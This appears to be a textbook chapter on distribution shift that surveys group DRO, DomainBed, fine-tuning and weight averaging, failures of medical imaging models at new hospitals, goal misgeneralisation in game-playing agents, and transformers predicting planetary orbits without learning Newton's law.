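Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) takes a more direct approach to known spurious features. Sagawa and colleagues divided the training data into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, and minimised the loss of whichever group had the highest average loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

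Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The algorithm also keeps a weight for each group and increases it when the group's loss is high, so that group counts more in the next updates to the network. Each training example needs a group label, so for Waterbirds someone has to record the background of every training photo. The trained network does not need these labels to make predictions.

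At first, the method did little on two of the three datasets. Large networks can classify every training example correctly, which leaves every group with a loss near zero, including the one the network will later do badly on. The method worked once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by stopping training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

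| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone made ERM worse on the two image datasets, because a network that cannot fit all its training examples fails first on the rare group. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

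Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a setting they tuned. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds, with the strong weight penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

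A simpler method uses the same labels to sample all the groups equally often. The researchers tuned this method, ERM and group DRO over the same grid of weight penalties and stopping times, and chose each network by its worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
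| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On the image datasets, most of the gain came from using group labels, regardless of the method. On MultiNLI, equal sampling gave too much weight to the smallest group at the expense of the others, while group DRO adjusts the weights during training.

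Kirichenko and colleagues nearly matched group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA by replacing only the readout of an ERM network, so group DRO's gains do not show that it produces a better representation than ERM.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods that train a model on several domains before it is tested on a new one. DomainBed initially had nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain pictures in different styles, VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita has photos from wildlife cameras in different places.

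For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. Every algorithm got 20 random combinations of settings for each held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

- Training-domain validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on unused images from the training domains.
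- Leave-one-domain-out validation omits each training domain in turn and takes the settings that do best on the omitted domains.
- Test-domain validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a developer would not normally have such images.

The table shows six of the algorithms. DANN, CORAL and MMD are designed to give the representation the same distribution in every domain. Group DRO here treats each domain as a group.

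| Algorithm | Coloured MNIST, training-domain validation | Coloured MNIST, test-domain validation | All seven, training-domain validation | All seven, leave-one-domain-out | All seven, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
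| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 51.8% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three rules. IRM had a large advantage on Coloured MNIST only when the researchers used data from the test domain to choose settings. That advantage accounts for IRM's slight lead in the last column. On the other six datasets, under the same rule, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

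Training-domain validation fails on Coloured MNIST because it favours networks that rely on colour. When the reversed domain is the new one, colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the validation images and shape in only 75%, so the selected network relies on colour and scores about 10% in the new domain. When one of the other domains is the new one, the training data include the reversed domain. Colour then predicts the label only about half the time, so even ERM should learn to use shape. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to what every algorithm scored. IRM can produce a network that ignores colour, but training-domain validation would not select it.

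ERM also did better than earlier research had suggested, reaching 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, where the best published results were 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that some competing methods might improve on ERM with the same changes. So part of the supposed advantage of specialised methods came from comparing them with weak versions of ERM.

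DomainBed may be somewhat unfair to methods with many settings. IRM, for example, depends on the weight and timing of its penalty, and 20 random combinations might miss the good ones. Six of the seven datasets also probably leave the relationship between image and label unchanged, so they do not test the problem IRM was designed for. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues later made this criticism of such benchmarks more generally. The results are good evidence that developers should not expect these methods to beat ERM on new picture styles or camera locations, but weaker evidence about reversed correlations.

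### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

How much the training domains differ is part of the explanation. Suppose Coloured MNIST has two training domains of equal size, and colour matches the label in 90% of images in the first. If the share in the second is between 60% and 90%, colour is the better cue overall, and a network trained with ERM relies on it. Below 60%, the network relies on shape instead, unless colour predicts the opposite label just as reliably. The domains can also differ too little for IRM to help. With shares of 84% and 86%, the squared derivatives for a network that uses only colour add up to 0.0006, compared with 0.015 for shares of 80% and 90%. Random variation in a small dataset could hide a signal that small.

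IRM therefore has an advantage only when the domains differ enough to show that a feature is spurious, but not so much that ERM also stops using it. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly note, in discussing their non-linear result, that IRM would be reliable if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, but that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

*When Shift Happens* (2026), a paper from the CISPA research centre in Germany, offers another explanation. It starts from the observations that ERM can match or beat specialised methods, and that ERM does better in new domains when it uses all the available variables instead of only the causes of the label. The paper attributes both to hidden common causes (hidden confounding). If the distribution of such a cause shifts, the relationship between the observed causes and the label changes too, and a rule that looked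 invariant stops working.

In the earlier river example, warm weather could be a hidden common cause of rain and snowmelt. Let $H$ be the warmth, $R$ the rain and $L$ the river's level, and suppose that

$$L=R+H+\varepsilon,\qquad R=H+\nu,$$

where $H$, $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1. In the training data, $H$ averages 0, and the best prediction from rainfall is $1.5R$, with a mean squared error of 1.5. In a warmer valley where $H$ averages 2, the best prediction is $1.5R+1$. The old rule is now too low by 1 on average, and its error rises to 2.5.

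If a thermometer measures $H$ with an error variance of 0.1, a rule that uses both rainfall and temperature has an error of 1.08 in the training data and only 1.11 in the warmer valley. A strictly causal rule would ignore the thermometer because it does not cause the river to rise. The paper likewise argues that informative but non-causal variables can reduce the harm from a shift in a hidden confounder. It also proves that good generalisation under such shifts requires learning relationships specific to each environment, like the extra 1 in the warmer valley.

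This explanation applies better to tables of named variables than to photographs. A developer can add a temperature reading to a table, but nobody knows which hidden confounders, if any, separate the domains in PACS. The variation among training domains more directly explains the results on Coloured MNIST, where we know exactly what changes.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

The methods above try to learn robust features from a biased dataset. Developers who start from a pretrained network may already have good features and need to keep them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning all of a network's weights with linear probing, which trains only a new readout. They also tried probing first and then fine-tuning from the new readout. The table gives averages over ten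 shifts.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how fine-tuning can do this. Suppose the right answer is $y=x_1+x_2$ and the pretrained network already computes the ideal feature, $z=x_1+x_2$. Its readout multiplies $z$ by $v$, which starts at 0. In all the training examples, $x_2$ is 0.

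Linear probing raises $v$ to 1, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and the weight on $x_1$, but not the weight on $x_2$, because $x_2$ is always 0 in training. Gradient descent with very small steps ends with $v=0.79$ and $z=1.27x_1+x_2$. This fits every training example, because $0.79 \times 1.27 \approx 1$. But for an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the network outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

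No single readout can repair this network, because the training data require $v=0.79$ and the new input requires $v=1$, so the failure is in the representation. Probing before fine-tuning avoids the damage in this example because it sets $v$ to 1, where the training loss is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. Their experiments on real networks support the practical advice more strongly than the mechanism. On one dataset of animal photos, fine-tuning changed the representations of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and of OOD images by 0.0167, a small difference in the direction the theory predicts. When they trained a linear probe before fine-tuning, both changes were nearly 20 times smaller, which suggests that starting with a good readout helps preserve the representation. Even when they chose the stopping time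 using OOD test data, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing under the same rule.

The average gap of 7 points comes mostly from three of the ten tests. When networks were trained on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings, fine-tuning reached 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Linear probing also led by about 18 points on each of two ImageNet tests, one of renditions and one of photos that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Fine-tuning did better on rebuilt test sets, where the shift is small, by 9.6 points on a CIFAR-10 set and 1.8 on ImageNet-V2. It also did better on the animal photos when the pretrained network was weaker (71% against 66% out of distribution). Preserving features is therefore useful only if the features are good and the new data differ enough from the fine-tuning data.

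### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tried to combine the robustness of a pretrained model with the accuracy of a fine-tuned one. They take the average of each weight before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run.

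When only the readout has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. If the original readout favours the right class for a sketch by 3 points and the fine-tuned one favours a wrong class by 1, the average still favours the right class by 1. Averaging helps when the two readouts make different mistakes. The original readout is worth keeping because fitting a new one to ImageNet improves CLIP's accuracy there but not on other test sets. In the published results that Wortsman and colleagues include for comparison, the new readout lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 84.2% on renditions and from 70.0% to 66.2% on ObjectNet.

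It is harder to explain why averaging works when all the layers have changed. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network no better than one with random weights. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues say that the exact shape of this path, and how errors on the original and shifted data relate along it, remain open questions.

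Averaging raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and increased accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value recommended when nothing is known about the task, it also beat ordinary fine-tuning under shift on six more datasets. The gains were 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photos, about 2 on each of two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the original data never fell by more than 0.3 points.

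Averaging also makes it easier to choose settings. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings could greatly affect robustness, and that the best settings could not be identified from accuracy on the fine-tuning data. A higher learning rate, for example, could improve accuracy on those data while lowering it under shift. High learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts in the earlier finding because the network was learning its features from the biased data, whereas in fine-tuning they can overwrite good features the network already has.

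*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems, aiming to combine the varied answers of an early version of the model with the higher accuracy of a later one. The results therefore concern a related trade-off rather than robustness to distribution shift.

### What a developer needs to know in advance

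None of these methods works without assumptions about the shift, but some need much more specific information than others.

| Method | What the developer supplies | When it can help |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The environment of each training example | The spurious correlations already vary between the training environments |
| Group DRO | The group of each training example | The shift changes the proportions of groups that the developer has identified |
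| DANN, CORAL and MMD | The domain of each training example | Matching the training domains also removes differences that matter in the new one |
| Probing before fine-tuning, or averaging weights | A pretrained network | The pretrained features already work on the new data |
| ERM with data augmentation | A set of alterations that should not change the label | The shift resembles those alterations |

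Group DRO had the largest gains over a well-tuned ERM, up to 41 points on CelebA's worst group, but the developer had to identify the spurious feature beforehand. IRM does not require this, but in DomainBed it needed labelled test-domain data to show its advantage. Linear probing before fine-tuning and weight averaging need no description of the shift, but the pretraining data must include the relevant kinds of image. A CLIP model that had never seen drawings, for example, would have much less robustness for these methods to preserve.

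Choosing the settings can require as much information as training. Sagawa and colleagues needed group labels in their validation data as well as their training data. If a validation set contains only 20 waterbirds on land and a network classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a developer could not reliably tell that network from one whose true accuracy is 88%.

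## Reports from hospitals: image models used at new sites

Medical image models often have to work in hospitals that supplied none of their training data. Developers can rarely list in advance everything that will differ there, because scanners, patients and the ways staff take images and record diagnoses all vary. The Camelyon17 benchmark tests one such change. Other researchers have tested models on scans from whole hospital systems, and a few have observed them being used in clinics.

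### Pneumonia scans from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied pneumonia classifiers of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues later used as an example of shortcut learning. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans. The table gives the AUC of three networks on scans from patients who were not in their training data.

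| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network lost 0.085 at the NIH. Their losses in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

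The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than on scans from either training hospital alone (0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai). It appears to have lost the most because its Indiana score is compared with the 0.931 it scored on a test set mixing scans from both hospitals. That score was inflated, because a network can separate many sick patients from healthy ones in the mixed set just by recognising the hospital.

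Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the scans and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861. At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 92% of the scans with pneumonia in the mixed set come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without it come from the NIH. Because the rule gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of these two shares, or 0.86.

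Another network was trained to identify the hospital and did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

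A network can find such clues even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images.

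To test whether differences in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals cause networks to use the hospital an image came from as a cue, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
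| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates scores at the training hospitals. The evidence that it harms performance elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana scores fall as expected, but the 95% confidence intervals for the most extreme set (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The researchers did not train a new readout on Indiana scans, so we cannot tell whether the networks' representations had lost information about pneumonia.

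### How researchers found the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Many developers of early COVID-19 detectors took positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive scans, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Domain-adversarial training could not have helped, because removing information about the source from the representation would also have removed information about the disease.

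The networks did very well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, in which both positive and negative scans came from one region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on scans from their own source and poorly on the first dataset, so taking all the scans from one region had not removed the problem.

The researchers checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity probably did not cause it. Published scans might also show clearer signs of COVID-19 than ordinary hospital scans, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

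They then identified the spurious features in three steps:

1. They made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows added by the publications' authors and the edges of the image.
2. They trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make negative scans look positive and positive scans look negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but often also changed the markers and image borders.
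3. They edited scans by hand. In one pair of scans, swapping the markers multiplied the detector's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative scan and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. At most 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

The edits are the most convincing evidence. They show that the markers could be decisive, but not how often they were.

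A model can also score as well at a new hospital without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, at both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector that uses sex can still score well at the new one. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This conclusion is a judgement, because they did not measure how much of the performance at new hospitals depended on such shortcuts.

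Careful data collection may remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that the positive and negative scans in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, differ in sharpness and contrast. It reports no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets may contain other shortcuts.

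### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Both X-ray studies used stored scans, so the models' answers didn't affect any patient's care. Google tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in working clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics in Thailand over eight months to observe and interview nurses, and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

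Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was designed to give a result within ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

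In the clinics, the system often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A system that rejects 20% of images and is right about 90% of the rest gives a correct result for only 72% of all images, but an accuracy score that leaves out the rejected images is still 90%.

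Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and nurses spent time retaking photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours. Even a perfectly accurate network would have caused the same delays. But when the system worked, nurses could refer patients sooner.

The researchers reduced unnecessary trips without changing the network. They had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of automatically referring those patients (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

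### How much accuracy current systems lose

Recent evaluations still usually find lower accuracy at new sites, but the size of the loss varies greatly. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of six studies, reports a drop in every one. The smallest was from 92.3% to 91.1% accuracy. In another study, sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, stayed at about 85% on older trauma patients, but specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), every model tested did worse on outside data, and the AUC for identifying cancer fell by an average of 0.12.

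Sometimes most of the loss comes from the threshold, the score above which a system reports disease. If every patient's score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because it depends only on how patients are ranked, but more healthy patients score above the threshold. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar pattern across collections of chest X-rays. Models usually kept a high sensitivity but lost specificity, and F1, a score that depends on the threshold, fell much more than AUC.

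The clearest example comes from breast cancer screening in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in 2023 without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the system's threshold using mammograms from 2016. The recall rate in the table is the share of women a reader would call back for more tests.

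| Screening service | System, first threshold | First human reader, same period | System, new threshold | First human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older mammograms, so the system still ranked the images well. A wrong threshold is a simple readout failure that a developer can correct by changing one number. The new threshold helped, but at the second service the system would still have recalled about twice as many women as the human reader. The AUC is based on only 73 cancers, all found at that screening, so it provides little evidence of how well the system detects cancers that the screening missed. Google built the system, and its researchers helped to run the study.

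Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied ProFound AI, a commercial system, to 22,673 mammograms taken at six Swiss sites in 2022 and 2023 (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). They first chose one threshold for all the mammography machines, then a separate one for each.

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Specificity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
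|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 83.1% |

With the shared threshold, the system missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. Scores on those images were about 10 points lower than on the others, on a scale of 0 to 100, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. The manufacturer said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so a plausible cause is that the system was trained on too few Philips images.

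A separate threshold recovered four of the missed cancers. Blum and colleagues still considered performance on the Philips machine poor and suggested that some machines may be unsuitable for the system. But with the separate threshold, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, close to 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. With so few cancers, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so all the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new patients.

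A threshold that works at a site may later stop working there. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK programme where the AI system would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, even though the hospitals and the AI system stayed the same.

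### Why the cause is hard to identify

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in chest X-ray classification, compared results from two centres, but the two test sets also differed in how common each disease was, the kinds of patients, and image resolution and brightness. Its organisers therefore warn against attributing the gap in scores to the centre alone.

A model's performance can drop even between datasets from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two datasets from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second. This drop is larger than either single-hospital pneumonia network had between the NIH and Mount Sinai, so researchers can't assume that moving to a new hospital caused a similar drop there.

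Comparing similar patients can help narrow down the cause of a drop in performance. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses data from five hospitals on a heart-valve procedure, and measures performance separately on outside patients who resemble those used to develop the model and on those who do not. A drop among similar patients would point to something other than the patient mix, such as differences in measurement or treatment. But matching can only account for what the hospitals recorded.

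Models can also fail at hospitals that supplied their training data. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) tested 41 models for outlining brain tumours at 32 institutions. Most models did well at most sites, but the top-ranked one failed on some cases at both contributing and new hospitals. If the study had covered only new hospitals, a reader might have blamed all the failures there on distribution shift.

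We can't determine from these studies how often medical models fail at new sites, because many models are never tested externally. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered included an external test, and it suggests that groups with stronger models may be more willing to run one. If so, published results would understate the problem. But striking failures may also be easier to publish than uneventful successes, which would make published results overstate it. Failures also go unreported when hospitals quietly stop using a system or never notice its mistakes.

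## Tests outside image recognition: game-playing agents and scientific models

Hospital studies rarely isolate the cause of a failure, but researchers who train a game-playing agent or a weather model can control exactly what its training data leave out. Their experiments show that these networks can fail the way image classifiers do, and they help distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in an accuracy score.

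In a spurious-feature failure, two cues agreed in training and the network relies on the wrong one. Each part of the new input may be familiar, and only the combination is new. In an extrapolation failure, the new input lies beyond the range of the training data, like a storm stronger than any on record, and the rule the network learned stops working there. This can happen without any misleading cue. Both are cases of support mismatch, because the test contains inputs that never occurred in training.

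### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In one experiment, the agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game. It started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and received a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 different levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

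The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13% of them, but a simple script that only moved or jumped to the right collected 55.50%, because many coins lay in its path. The agent may have done slightly better only because it survived longer. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

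The agent's skill survived because the training levels varied. A memorised sequence of jumps would have failed on the next level, so training favoured a general ability to get past obstacles. But the coin's position never varied, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level. The network that told stars from moons by their position had the same problem. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, which would be a form of simplicity bias.

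They call this failure goal misgeneralisation. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent's "goal" here is simply the reward that its behaviour would suit. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let $\pi^R$ be the best policy for the intended reward $R$. Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as the existence of another reward $R'$ for which

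$$\pi\approx\pi^{R'}\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in training},\qquad \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in the new environment.}$$

In CoinRun, $R$ rewards getting the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can still use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward, which guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and in a test on 950 images, a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. An actor that followed these estimates would have stayed at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent continued through it each of the 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had therefore come to depend on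 different cues, even though they share most of their layers and so use largely the same representation. The experiment does not show whether that representation also encoded the coin's position, because the researchers did not train a probe to detect it.

### How much variation fixes the goal

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

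More variation was needed in a maze game where the agent had to reach some cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let its position vary within a growing region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly an error, since nothing in the training data showed whether colour or shape mattered.

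A third game shows that the two goals do not have to match perfectly in training. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless.

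Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without showing it any rewards for moved coins. Their method compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between them by looking at an example image for each, which supplied the information that the original training data lacked. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. The method is proprietary and the researchers tested it on only one game, so this is limited evidence that it would work elsewhere.

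### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A scientific model can make excellent predictions without learning the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

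Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

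They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions, searching for a formula that fit them. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities as input recovered Newton's law every time.

The strange formulas are probably just what a search returns when the predictions follow no simple law, rather than descriptions of anything inside the network. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit when its sun is far heavier, so a list of positions contains little information about one of the two masses in the formula. But a model that applied Newton's law with the wrong mass would still predict a force that falls with the square of the distance,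 and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

The researchers also ran a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It differs from the probes described earlier, which read information from a frozen network:

1. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the true state of the system, here the masses, relative positions and velocities.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
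3. Check whether the copies give similar predictions for inputs in similar states and different predictions for inputs in different states.

With 100 such datasets, the orbit model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

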